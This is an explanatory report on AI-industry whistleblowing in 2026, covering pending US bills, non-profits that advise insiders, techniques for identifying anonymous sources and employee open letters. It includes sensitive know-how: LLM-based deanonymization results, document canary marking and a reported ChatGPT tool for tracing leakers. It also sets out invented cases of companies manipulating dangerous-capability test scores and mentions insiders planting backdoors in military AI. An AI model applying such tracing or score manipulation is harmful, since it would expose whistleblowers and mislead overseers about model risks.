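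In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026), the draft would override state laws on AI model development for three years. It would also require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo outside audits twice a year and report critical incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. Sayidali and colleagues say the draft also included whistleblower protections, which they rated below those in Grassley's bill.

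The effect on the researcher whose company skipped the biology test would depend on which parts Congress passed. She could lose her claim that the company violated SB 53. But if the federal law required the company to follow its framework, skipping the test would become a federal violation, and Grassley's bill would protect her for reporting it. She would be worst off if Congress overrode the state law and dropped the federal whistleblower provisions.

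Trahan and Obernolte also wrote the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Citing Politico, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that by late November Trahan was reworking the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte. The new version would override only less stringent state laws, expand incident reporting, and add audits of AI systems that help build new models. The roundup's summary of the changes does not mention whistleblowers, so it does not show whether the protections in the June draft survived.

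The phrase "less stringent" would be difficult to apply to whistleblower law. SB 53 requires a more serious danger than Grassley's bill does, but it also entitles employees to an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates. If a federal law copied Grassley's provisions, a court might have to compare it with SB 53 either as a whole or rule by rule.

### Progress in Congress

Grassley introduced the bill on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats, and the US Senate referred it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. Grassley chairs the Judiciary Committee, so he could not schedule a vote on the bill himself. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that twenty-two groups wrote in support of the bill to Bill Cassidy, who could schedule a vote as chair of the health committee. PolicySoup's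 *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a tracking page, lists the bill as in committee and shows no hearings.

In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote, because Congress treats the defence bill as one it must pass. Legislators had not settled the bill's final contents by the end of November, when they were also trying to add restrictions on chip exports.

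In late September Grassley tried to pass his original bill by unanimous consent. This procedure avoids a formal vote, but any senator can block it, as CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs* explains. The attempt failed, according to Legal 500, which does not name an objector or give a reason. Separate talks on a bipartisan AI safety bill had also stalled by 29 September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

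If the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 without passing S. 1792 or H.R. 3460, both bills lapse. Supporters would then have to introduce a new bill, gather sponsors and start again in committee. The protections could still become law before that date if the final defence bill includes the amendment.

The November elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers of the next Congress, with 56 of the 100 seats in the Senate. Opponents can delay a bill indefinitely with a filibuster, and ending one takes 60 votes, so a new whistleblower bill would still need votes from at least four Republicans.

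## Independent organisations that advise and shield insiders

Grassley's bill would protect an employee who reports a danger to an official, but many insiders aren't yet sure there is one. A tester who dislikes how her company scored an evaluation may first want to ask an outsider whether the practice is normal. If she asks a friend at another laboratory, she could be fired for leaking.

Several non-profit organisations offer insiders a safer way to seek advice. AIWI, the Berlin group that campaigned for companies to publish their reporting policies, runs Third Opinion, which finds independent experts to answer insiders' questions. Psst, founded in 2024, can hold a report until a colleague submits something similar. The Signals Network, which journalists, whistleblowers and lawyers set up in 2017, offers legal advice, counselling, safe housing and money.

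### Who may use them and who reads the message

The table draws on AIWI's description of its *Third Opinion* service, Psst's answers to common questions, and The Signals Network's *How we support whistleblowers*.

| | Third Opinion | Psst | The Signals Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | People working on frontier AI; also lawyers and journalists who want a claim checked | Anyone with inside information, with priority for technology and the US government | Whistleblowers in any sector, and journalists who have one as a source |
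| First contact | Online form, through the anonymity network Tor | Encrypted online "Safe", or Signal if urgent | Proton email or Signal |
| Readers | AIWI's staff, then experts the insider accepts | Psst's lawyers, either at once or only after a match | The whistleblower protection team |
| Records | The conversation, until 21 days pass without activity | The encrypted report, plus a readable company name and area of work | No deletion period given; shares nothing without consent |
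| Cost to the insider | No fee listed | First consultation free | Free |
| Limits | Does not want confidential details or help with disclosures | Usually refers individual workplace disputes elsewhere | Does not promise anyone support in advance |

If a case goes beyond the first consultation with Psst, outside lawyers may work for free or for a share of any money the client wins, according to *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight* (Jones, 2025). The Signals Network also has a fund for legal fees, relocation and living expenses, but not long-term expenses (AIWI, *The Signals Network Whistleblower Protection Fund (WPF)*).

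Some insiders need legal representation. AIWI's *Contact Hub*, a directory of groups that provide it, lists Whistleblower Aid, which represented the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen. About half of Whistleblower Aid's cases are in technology, and it charges only a small share of any SEC reward. The Government Accountability Project has defended more than 8,000 whistleblowers over forty years, for free or at reduced rates. WHISPeR specialises in national security. A researcher in London could get free advice from Protect, which handles about 3,000 cases a year but is not a law firm. AIWI acknowledges that most of these groups have no AI experts and offers to supply some.

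### One question to Third Opinion

Suppose a company tests whether its model could help someone build a biological weapon. The test has 100 questions and the company's threshold is 60%. The model answers 70 questions, 49 of them correctly, and refuses the other 30. The company counts the refusals as failures and reports a score of 49%. A tester notices that the model got 70% of the questions it answered right, and wonders whether this scoring method is acceptable.

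She fills in AIWI's form on her own computer and receives login details. AIWI doesn't store email addresses, so she has to keep checking for a reply. Its rule for questions is to consider whether a knowledgeable colleague reading them could work out the source. Her first draft mentions biology, 100 questions and 30 refusals, which anyone who had seen the results would recognise.

She then joins an anonymous call with her camera off, and AIWI's staff help her rewrite the question as "When a developer tests for a dangerous capability, when may it count refusals as failures?" AIWI recruits experts for each question. She can suggest names or turn down anyone she doesn't trust. The experts must accept confidentiality terms before they see the question, and they don't learn her name or her employer's. Their answers can take several weeks, and she can send further questions through AIWI.

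Suppose they reply that the practice is fine if refusals are rare or if the company also tests a version of the model that doesn't refuse, but that it is a problem if the refused questions could change the conclusion. She can then work out for herself that the model would reach the threshold if it answered 11 of the 30 refused questions correctly. At the 70% rate it managed on the others, it would get 21 right and score 70% overall. This gives her a good argument for asking her manager to rerun the test without refusals, and she has disclosed nothing confidential.

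But the experts could not tell her whether 70% is the right rate to assume. The model may refuse the most dangerous questions, which may also be the hardest. A biologist who read all 30 refused questions might expect the model to get only five right, for a total of 54%, and conclude that the company's result was sound. He would need the transcripts to notice a problem she had not thought to ask about, such as a faulty filter that had cut off good answers and recorded them as refusals.

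She could keep some of the detail by inventing numbers, for example by describing a model that refuses a quarter of the questions and scores ten points below the threshold. The experts could then do the arithmetic, but she can't invent a substitute for the questions. The experts also can't say much about whether other companies score refusals the same way, since AIWI's answers about industry practice rely on public information.

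Finding independent experts is also difficult. AIWI wants experts with no meaningful ties to an insider's employer, but insiders don't have to name their employer, so they must do some of the vetting themselves. Many of the people who know most about evaluations have worked with several leading developers, as METR has with OpenAI and Anthropic. The most independent experts may therefore know less about what companies actually do.

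### What legal privilege adds

Lawyer-client privilege generally prevents a court from forcing a client or her lawyer to reveal what they told each other in confidence for the purpose of legal advice. AIWI can promise confidentiality, but it warns people who ask for help choosing a support group that the conversation is not privileged and could be disclosed in legal proceedings. Third Opinion protects people mainly by having little to reveal. It holds questions without identifying details, does not hold names, and keeps no conversation after 21 days of inactivity.

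The tester could describe the real test to a lawyer, but the lawyer might not understand it. Where the law permits, AIWI offers to introduce the lawyer to the experts it found. American courts have sometimes extended privilege to specialists whom a lawyer needs to understand a client, starting with an accountant in *United States v. Kovel* (1961). Such an arrangement might let the biologist discuss the 30 questions without her employer being able to demand a record of the conversation. It would not necessarily excuse her for showing the expert the questions, because the federal trade-secret immunity mentions lawyers and officials but not the experts who help them.

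Privilege also protects only communications, not the facts in them, as the Supreme Court explained in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). If the tester sued over her dismissal, her employer could not ask what she had told her lawyer, but it could question her under oath about whether she had copied the transcripts. Giving a company document to her lawyer would not make it privileged either.

Insiders cannot always tell when attorney-client privilege begins. The Signals Network treats communications from clients seeking legal advice as privileged and all others as confidential. It does not represent anyone until it has confirmed this in writing and the person has signed an agreement. American courts usually also protect what a person tells a lawyer while deciding whether to hire her, but that protection would not normally cover a message to a counsellor about somewhere to stay. An insider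 therefore has reason to ask, before describing any evidence, whether she is talking to a lawyer and whether the conversation concerns legal advice.

Chatbots do not offer this protection. Rastello reports in *Why requests from would-be whistleblowers are surging* that several people approached The Signals Network because ChatGPT had recommended it. The Signals Network's *Whistleblowers, Stop Using AI Chatbots* warns that companies can store and review chatbot conversations and that litigants can request them. An OpenAI employee who described her worry to ChatGPT would be entering it into her employer's product.

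### Holding a report until others match it

An information escrow holds a report unread until enough other people have submitted matching ones. It is meant to solve what Psst's co-founder Jennifer Gibson calls the "first mover problem", in which several colleagues may share a concern without knowing it because nobody wants to speak first. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Boeing, where ten more employees went public after the whistleblower Joshua Dean died. Each had seen safety hazards, but they hadn't known about one another and so could not present the whole story.

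Evidence about an AI evaluation can be just as scattered. Suppose a company's threshold for hacking ability is 30% of test tasks, and its new model completes 34 of 100. A manager removes eight of the successes, saying the test environment was faulty. This leaves 26 successes in 92 tasks, or 28%, and the company releases the model.

Three employees each find something slightly odd. An analyst knows about the eight deletions but assumes there was a fault. An engineer has logs showing that the environment worked normally but doesn't know why a manager asked about it. An editor saw the figure in the draft system card change from 34% to 28% the night before the launch and assumed it was a correction. None of them has much to report alone, but together they can show that the company got the figure below its threshold only by discarding results for a reason its own logs contradict.

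Suppose all three leave notes in Psst's Safe over several months and ask for contact only if there is a match. Their browsers encrypt the notes before sending them. Psst's lawyers can read the company name and area of work, but do not open the analyst's note when it arrives alone. When the engineer's note arrives with the same company name and area of work, they decrypt both and speak to each employee separately. Neither employee learns who the other is unless they later decide to work together. The editor's note then supplies the remaining information, and the lawyers can help the group approach a regulator, Congress or a journalist.

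A group can also make each member harder to identify. Gibson told TIME that this helped former Microsoft employees who were among Psst's first clients. They disclosed that the company was marketing AI to oil producers while promoting it as a way to cut carbon emissions. Microsoft could not immediately tell who had provided the information, so it could not single anyone out.

Requiring more matches gives the first person more protection but makes it less likely that anyone will read her report. If each of the three employees has an independent one-in-three chance of using the Safe, at least two will do so about 26% of the time, and all three less than 4% of the time. An escrow is also a poor choice for someone who wants to stop a release next week, because her note may stay sealed long after the launch. Psst lets her ask for a lawyer immediately instead, and aims to arrange a meeting within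 five days.

Choosing what counts as a match is difficult too. Psst loosely modelled the Safe on Callisto, a system for reporting sexual assault at colleges, according to the Global Investigative Journalism Network's article *New Tools to Reduce the Risks for Whistleblowers*. Callisto looks for reports that identify the same attacker, so a match is almost certainly meaningful. Two employees who both choose the label "AI safety" may be worried about entirely different models. But if the engineer had filed his logs under "security", Psst might have missed the connection. Broad labels produce more false matches, and the lawyers have to open both notes to discover that a match is false.

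Trapp's *Selfhood in the Shadows* describes a more secure design that Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab developed with Psst. The employee's device encrypts her report and splits it into fragments, which it sends to servers run by different organisations. The servers send their fragments to the lawyers only when enough reports with the same labels have arrived. The lawyers would still have the key, but they would have nothing to decrypt until then. Rebuilding a report takes more than one fragment, but not all of them, so one broken or dishonest server can neither destroy the report nor reveal it.

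The lab also built ways for employees to prove where they work without giving their names. In one, an employee emails herself a randomly generated grocery list from her work account, and the company's mail server adds a digital signature that confirms where the message came from. This would keep out outsiders, but not an employee who submitted a false report at the company's request. If Psst told that employee about a match, she would learn that somebody else had reported something, though not who.

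These tools are prototypes. Psst's *About US* was still advertising for an engineer to build the next version of the Safe in mid-2026.

### Requests, cases and results

Gibson told GIJN that Psst had received roughly 100 requests in its first year, including 55 submissions to the Safe. She said the system had found at least one match, but most people wanted to speak to a lawyer straight away. So far, Psst has mostly worked as a legal advice service that also accepts encrypted submissions. One of the 55 submissions came from Attaullah Baig, WhatsApp's former head of security. Psst helped him find an employment lawyer, and he sued Meta, WhatsApp's owner, alleging that it had ignored serious security flaws.

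Demand for The Signals Network's help has grown much faster than the help it can give. Its *Impact Report 2025* (2026) records 556 requests and 79 people supported, or 14% of those who asked. The report's growth rates imply that the share was about 26% in 2024. Some of those not supported may have had problems outside the organisation's remit. But after 220 more requests in the first three months of 2026, The Signals Network admitted in *This is a wake up call* (2026) that its team could not help everyone.

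Few of these cases involve AI. The Signals Network's *2025 in focus* reports that 11% of the 79 people the organisation supported in 2025, or about nine, came from technology, including AI. AIWI's directory says that a third of roughly 40 cases in an earlier year, or about 13, came from technology. The number of technology cases may therefore have fallen while the total nearly doubled, perhaps because more US government employees asked for help. All but one of the 79 people stayed anonymous, and the one public case concerned deaths in a Californian sheriff's custody.

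The Signals Network budgeted $738,000 for the year to June 2026. Of this, $105,000 was for the whistleblower protection programme, not counting staff and consultants. Spread over 79 people, that is about $1,300 each, so anyone facing a long lawsuit will depend heavily on lawyers who work for free.

Outcomes for people who get help are harder to determine. AIWI has collected the stories of six named whistleblowers and 16 anonymous ones from AI and large technology companies. One gave testimony that shaped European and British laws on online safety, and another's reports contributed to a recall of two million vehicles. But people become well-known whistleblowers partly because their disclosures had an effect, so these stories are weak evidence of how often speaking up works. AIWI's description of Third Opinion does not give the number of questions it has handled. The service would also struggle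 to find out whether its advice was good, because it deletes its conversations and doesn't ask for names.

### Objections and the organisations' replies

Users of these services have to trust people they can't check. Outside specialists regularly test GlobaLeaks, the open-source software behind Third Opinion, but users can't verify how AIWI runs its copy. AIWI says that complete security is impossible and asks users to leave out details so that a security failure would reveal little.

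Psst requires more trust because it collects the evidence itself. TIME pointed out that its lawyers are a single point of failure because they hold the key to the Safe, which a company could sue to obtain. Users also have to trust the server that delivers the web page, and legal privilege offers no protection from an adversary who ignores the law. Psst promises to fight any demand for its deposits. Gibson accepts that the system has limits, but argues that relying on the few people willing to wreck their careers is riskier. This is a fair defence of having such a service, though an employee who would otherwise have stayed silent still takes a new risk by using it.

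The organisations also have ties to one another. Gibson ran The Signals Network's whistleblower programme before co-founding Psst, and Psst's staff attorney also worked at The Signals Network. AIWI's directory lists its own current host, Whistleblower-Netzwerk. These ties probably make referrals easier, but an insider who consults two of the groups may get a less independent second opinion than she expects, and a serious leak at one could frighten people away from the others.

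These groups' funding and campaigning could also raise doubts about their neutrality. The Signals Network thanks the Future of Life Institute, which grades AI companies on safety, as one of its supporters. Psst told Jones that its money came from individual donors and a private technology foundation that the article does not name. A company could argue that such backers give the groups a reason to encourage alarming disclosures, while an insider might fear that technology money would make them too cautious. AIWI also campaigns for stronger laws, including the federal bill that Gitau and colleagues analysed, and a dramatic case would help that campaign. AIWI says that it has no ties to any AI company or government, does not see the companies as enemies, and never acts on a question without the insider's consent.

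AIWI says it shares the companies' interest in avoiding false alarms, and hopes an expert's answer will relieve most worries. Suppose 100 insiders ask for advice and 20 of them have found a serious problem. The experts recognise 16 of the 20, but are also alarmed by 24 of the 80 harmless cases. If those 40 insiders go on to see a lawyer, 40% of them are right to worry, compared with 20% of those who asked. The other four insiders with a serious problem drop their concern because an expert told them it was nothing.

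Removing details from the questions makes both kinds of mistake more likely, and AIWI does not guarantee that its experts are correct. The experts can reduce the risk by saying which missing facts would change their answer. The tester who asked about refusals could then check those facts herself, since she still has access to the results.

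## How anonymous sources are identified

OpenAI reportedly uses a special version of ChatGPT to identify employees who speak to journalists anonymously. When an article about the company's internal affairs appears, OpenAI's security team gives the text to this system, which can search internal documents and employees' Slack and email messages, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT to hunt down internal leakers*. The system finds files and channels that contain the published information and shows who had access to them.

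The claim comes from one unnamed person who spoke to The Information. The Decoder's article includes no comment from OpenAI and says it is unclear whether the company has caught anyone this way. OpenAI has also advertised for an investigator to find insider threats "by correlating data from various sources", according to MSPoweruser's *OpenAI now hires investigators to crack down on leakers from inside*.

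Investigators could always check who had opened a file, but they first had to find which of many thousands of files matched the article. A language model can find the matching file quickly. The match doesn't show which of the people with access talked, and the search will miss a source who heard the result in conversation. Suppose a company has 4,000 employees, and such a tool flags the real source 90% of the time but also flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag about 40 innocent people, usually along with the source, so the company would need other evidence.

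### The traces a source leaves

Investigators often start with access logs, which can record who opened, downloaded or printed a file, and when. In 2017 Reality Winner, who worked for a contractor to the US National Security Agency, mailed a secret report on Russian hacking to a news site. The site showed a copy to the government to check that it was genuine, and creases in the pages suggested that it had been printed. The agency's records showed that six people had printed the report. Of the six, only Winner had emailed the news site from her work computer, in an unrelated message about a podcast.

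Using her personal email account did not help Winner, because she used it on a computer her employer could search. Companies can record much of the activity on the laptops and phones they manage, including the websites employees visit and the files they copy. Some software also captures the screen, so it can record messages even when the app encrypts them.

A company can also give each reader a slightly different copy of a document. Elon Musk has said that Tesla once caught a leaker by sending apparently identical emails with either one or two spaces between sentences. Twelve such gaps allow 4,096 (2^12) versions, enough to give each employee of a 4,000-person company a different one. If the company varies the wording instead of the spacing, even a short quotation in a newspaper can identify the copy.

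Metadata is information about a message or file other than its content, such as who sent it, to whom and when. An employer that cannot read an employee's message may still see that her laptop contacted a newspaper an hour after she opened a test report. The report may also contain the name of the last person to edit it.

### What encrypted messaging and Tor conceal

Signal encrypts messages so that only the sender's and recipient's devices can decrypt them. The organisation behind it also keeps very little information about its users. When a US grand jury demanded an account's records in 2016, the organisation could supply only the time the user had created the account and the date it had last connected. However, anyone who gets hold of the recipient's unlocked phone can read any messages the recipient hasn't deleted.

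Tor sends a user's traffic through a series of relays run by volunteers, so no single relay has both her internet address and the address of the site she is visiting. Many newsrooms receive documents through SecureDrop, a submission system that works over Tor. The newsroom doesn't learn the source's internet address, so a court can't make it hand the address over.

Whoever runs the network a source connects from can often see that she is using Tor. In 2013 a Harvard student emailed bomb threats through Tor to avoid an exam. Investigators looked at who had used Tor on the university's wireless network shortly before the emails arrived, and he confessed when they questioned him. Tor had hidden what he was doing, but too few people on the network were using it to prevent him from being identified.

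| Clue | Encrypted messaging | Tor-based submission |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the message on its way | Concealed | Concealed |
| Source's identity, from the recipient | Partly, if she uses a pseudonym | Concealed unless she reveals it |
| Use of the tool, from a workplace network | Often visible | Often visible |
| Activity on a monitored device | Not concealed | Not concealed |
| Company's log of who opened the file | Not concealed | Not concealed |
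| Marks in the document | Not concealed | Not concealed |
| Facts that only a few people know | Not concealed | Not concealed |

Both tools protect the connection between a source and the person she contacts, but an investigator can start from a published article and work back through the company's own records without breaking that connection.

### Finding an author with a language model

A source who writes under a pseudonym, for instance on a blog or forum, gives investigators more text to analyze. Investigators have long compared habits of style, such as word choice and sentence length. In 2013 this technique helped to confirm that J. K. Rowling had written a crime novel as Robert Galbraith, but the newspaper that commissioned the comparison already had a tip naming her. Without a shortlist of candidates, such comparisons used to be slow and expensive.

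Language models have made it much cheaper to identify people who post anonymously, as Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) found in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*. They chose 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles, so that they could check the results. They used a model to remove names, links and other direct identifiers, then gave a summary of each person's posts to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent named 226 of the 338 correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and almost always declined to guess at the others. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

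Those users had made no effort to hide, but a smaller experiment comes closer to the position of an anonymous source. Anthropic had published partly redacted transcripts of interviews with 125 scientists about how they used AI. Lermen and colleagues ran their agent on the 33 who had talked about their past research, and judged that it identified nine correctly and two wrongly. They had no answer key, so the true figures are uncertain. Another researcher, Li, had already identified six scientists from 24 of the transcripts by matching descriptions of their projects to published papers. An insider who describes an evaluation in her own words may be just as easy to match to an internal report, even if she disguises her style.

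Lermen and colleagues also built a system for searching large groups. One model extracts details such as jobs, interests and writing habits from a person's posts. The system then searches for profiles that are similar in meaning, and other models choose the best match from a shortlist and assign it a confidence score. Given 987 LinkedIn profiles and about 89,000 Hacker News accounts, the system found the right account for 45% of the people when it was set so that 99% of its guesses were correct. An older method that compared fixed attributes, such as employers and cities, found 0.1%.

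A larger pool of candidates gave people little extra protection. When 90% of its guesses were correct, the system identified 68% of people among 1,000 candidates and 55% among 89,000. How much they had written about the same subjects mattered far more. In another experiment, the researchers split the posts of 9,781 Reddit users who discussed films into two profiles per user, then tried to match the profiles. They matched 3% of users who had mentioned only one film in both profiles and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

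This method therefore has little text to analyze in a one-sentence newspaper quotation, especially if the reporter paraphrases. There is much more in a year of pseudonymous posts about AI safety, and an employer may have years of the author's Slack messages to compare them with. However, none of these experiments compared public posts with workplace messages, and Lermen and colleagues accept that people who had publicly linked their accounts were probably easier to find than most.

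They expect the low rate of wrong guesses to hold up better outside the laboratory. An employer should be careful about relying on this, because in the tests described here the right person was always among the candidates. The author of an anonymous post about a company may be a contractor or former employee whose messages the company doesn't hold, in which case every name the system produces is wrong.

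### From 4,000 suspects to five

An anonymity set is the group of people who could each be the source of a disclosure. Its size can be expressed in bits, roughly the number of yes-or-no questions an investigator would need to identify one person if each answer halved the group. For *n* equally likely suspects, this is the base-2 logarithm of *n*.

Suppose a company with 4,000 staff runs a biological risk test on a new model three times. The model exceeds the company's threshold in the first two runs and falls below it in the third, and the draft system card mentions only the third. A tester tells a reporter. The table uses invented numbers to show how each further detail in the reporter's article would narrow the search for the source.

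| What the article adds | People who fit | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| An employee doubts the company's tests | 4,000 | about 12 bits |
| The model exceeded the threshold in two of three runs | 60 who saw the results | 5.9 bits |
| The source worked on the test | 15 | 3.9 bits |
| A manager said in a meeting that there was no time for a fourth run | 5 | 2.3 bits |

The details that help identify the tester also make her story believable. If the article reports only that an employee has doubts, the company can reply that it has confidence in its testing, and readers can't judge who is right. Once the article mentions the three runs, the company has a definite claim to confirm or deny. But that detail removes about six of the tester's twelve bits of protection, more than the next two clues combined. If the article adds that she worked on the test, readers know she isn't repeating gossip,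 and the manager's remark suggests that the company knew the result was doubtful. With those details included, only five people could be the source.

The figures also assume that the company suspects all five people equally. If the tester had objected at the meeting, the company might give her a 60% chance of being the source and each of the others 10%, which leaves only 1.8 bits of uncertainty. Someone who first raises her doubt internally, as most company policies encourage, becomes the obvious suspect if the story later appears in the press.

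On those odds, a company that dismissed her would have a 40% chance of dismissing an innocent person. California's section 1102.5 protects an employee whose employer wrongly believes she reported a violation to the government, but not one wrongly suspected of talking to a newspaper. A company can also suspect the wrong people because it assumes there was only one source. If an analyst had described the three runs, and an assistant who had never seen the results had repeated the manager's remark, all five people who fitted both clues would be innocent.

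A reporter can leave the meeting out of her story and use what she knows about it to question the company, though her question may reveal that someone in the room has talked. She can also wait until more people know the result. If the company circulates the full results to 300 staff, the set of possible sources grows from 60 people to 300, and identifying one of them takes 8.2 bits of information. But the company may have released the model by then. Third Opinion's staff face the same trade-off when they remove identifying details from a question.

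The conflict is less severe when the evidence goes to a regulator, which can examine the details without publishing them. The regulator still has to be careful about what it asks for, because demanding the first two runs of one biological test would reveal to the company almost exactly what the tester had disclosed. It could avoid this by demanding the records of every dangerous-capability test that year.

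### The companies' reasons for watching staff

AI companies have good reasons to know who opens their files. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024) reports that in early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details about the design of its technology from employees' discussions, but not from the systems where the company builds and keeps its models. In January 2026 a former Google engineer was convicted of economic espionage for stealing confidential information about Google's AI technology to benefit businesses in China.

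Republican Senator Jim Banks cited that conviction in an October 2026 letter to the Pentagon and the White House budget office, as IANS reported in *US senator warns of China threat in military AI models*. He warned that a malicious employee could steal weights, reveal how the armed forces use AI or insert a hidden backdoor into a military system. The letter identified no new case of espionage at the Pentagon's suppliers.

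Test results can be dangerous too. A transcript of a model giving working instructions for making a pathogen could help an attacker, no matter who leaked it or why. A responsible insider might describe the result without sharing the transcript, but her employer can't know beforehand that she will be careful.

A spy and a whistleblower can look similar in an access log, because both may open files they don't need for their current work, copy them and contact someone outside the company. But the weights of a large model can be a terabyte or more, while a test report may be only a few pages. A company can therefore guard against the theft of weights by restricting who can reach them and blocking large transfers, without reading everyone's messages.

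A tool that starts from news articles is much less useful against espionage, because spies seldom give what they steal to reporters. It may still protect valuable secrets, since competitors can learn from an article about a new model design. It can also discourage employees from revealing that a company's security is poor. Two anonymous sources told reporters about the 2023 breach at OpenAI. Aschenbrenner, who had written a memo calling OpenAI's security inadequate, lost his job after the company searched his digital records.

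### What the insider-threat bill would require

On 29 September 2026 Banks and Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, introduced the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act (S. 5601). According to The Vanguard USA (2026), the bill would apply to companies that hold or seek at least $100 million in Pentagon contracts involving AI. They must also either have spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over three years or use a model from a company that has.

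The Pentagon would have 180 days after the bill became law to write regulations. Contractors would then have to report how they vet staff, control access, reduce insider threats and protect their models from theft or tampering. They would submit this information with each bid and recertify it at least every 90 days. They would also have to disclose any material incident that they knew or suspected had affected a model's security, such as someone accessing a system or moving data out of it without permission. If something presented an acute national security risk, they would have 72 hours to notify the Pentagon, which would have seven days to tell the armed services committees in Congress. The bill also calls for voluntary guidance on reducing insider threats.

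The Vanguard USA's summary mentions no exception for protected disclosures. Without one, a company could be unsure what to do about a tester who downloads the three biological results and sends them to an inspector general. It might report the download as a suspected exfiltration before anyone had established whether she acted lawfully. The Pentagon's definition of a material incident would determine whether her disclosure affected "the security of their models". A company that feared losing a large contract would have reason to report doubtful cases, and the summary does not specify whether the reports would name the employees involved.

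Banks has also described defence-bill language that would make AI contractors report "potential insider threats", according to Fox's *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs*. An employer could see an employee as a potential threat just for reading old test logs late at night.

Employees of defence contractors already have some protection under 10 U.S.C. 4701, which forbids contractors to punish them for telling Congress, an inspector general or certain other officials about a violation of law related to a defence contract, or about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The law also covers reports to a manager responsible for investigating misconduct. It is less clear whether it applies to "other transactions", the more flexible agreements that the Pentagon often uses for AI prototypes. The summary of S. 5601 does not suggest that the bill would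 repeal these protections, but an employee could win a retaliation case years later and still find that her employer had reported her as a security risk.

The reporting duties could also help some whistleblowers. If a company hid from the Pentagon that its weights had been stolen, it would break a federal regulation, and section 1102.5 would protect a Californian employee who reported this to the government. If the company knowingly gave a false certification to win a contract, it might also violate the False Claims Act, which protects employees who try to stop such frauds and lets them sue on the government's behalf for a share of the money recovered. These protections would be more useful to someone with Aschenbrenner's worries about security than to a tester who thinks an evaluation was too short.

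Other proposals differ in how much they offer insiders. Jackson's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), written for the House defence bill, would have the Pentagon issue voluntary guidance to AI contractors on vetting, auditing, monitoring and anomaly detection, but it does not mention protected disclosures. *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes a proposed Pentagon programme that would give contractors' staff a way to report AI systems that operate outside approved guardrails or could foreseeably cause unintended harm. Senator Adam Schiff's HALO Act, a bill on autonomous weapons, would add whistleblower protections with confidential and anonymous channels for personnel who report safety concerns or misuse of AI, according to MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use*.

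Congress could make S. 5601 safer for whistleblowers by stating that a lawful report to an official is not a security incident, and by forbidding contractors to use their monitoring systems to identify who made one. Contractors could still investigate the theft of model weights or the publication of a dangerous transcript. They would sometimes have to start investigating before they knew which kind of disclosure had occurred, so the rule would also need to limit what they could do with a whistleblower's name if they discovered it by accident.

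## Employee networks and open letters in 2026

A tester who signs a letter with a thousand other people is much harder to single out than one of five people suspected of a leak. In 2026, employees of competing AI companies signed two large open letters, met to discuss the break-in at Hugging Face and formed an organisation for worried staff. Most of what they have said publicly is about how fast the companies are developing AI, with very little about whether a particular evaluation was sound.

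### From a Pentagon dispute to "Pacing the Frontier"

In the February letter, employees of Google and OpenAI urged their leaders not to let the military use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. The Pentagon wanted both companies to accept terms that Anthropic had refused, and the employees thought it was playing the companies off against each other. "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand," they wrote, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). By 10 March nearly 900 people had signed, and Fortune (2026) reported that employees of rival companies had also joined a court filing in support of Anthropic.

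In July, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gathered to discuss what to do, and many agreed that the companies were building AI too quickly. Nine of the dozen employees who spoke to The New York Times gave this account, in an article republished by The Irish Times.

A week after the disclosure, on 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI systems might soon do much of the research that produces their successors, and that each company was under too much competitive pressure to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing this work if necessary. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the statement. Recruiting the many executives who signed probably took longer than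 a week, so the break-in may have added signatures to a project already under way.

| | "Right to Warn", June 2024 | "We Will Not Be Divided", February 2026 | "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures | 13 | nearly 900 by March | 1,134 on the first day |
| Share anonymous | 46% | about half of the first 450 | 24% |
| Addressed to | AI companies | Google and OpenAI | US government |
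| Main request | Freedom to raise concerns about risk | Refusal of the Pentagon's terms | Means of slowing AI development if necessary |

*Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*, published by Engadget, gives the figures for anonymous signatures on the February letter. The July figures come from *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the signature list saved on the first day.

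The July statement called for preparations for a slowdown but not for a slowdown itself, and it did not name the worst dangers, as thezvi pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. This made it easy for people with quite different views to sign. Danny Sawyer of Google considered deliberate pacing extremely difficult and potentially more harmful than helpful, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. He signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

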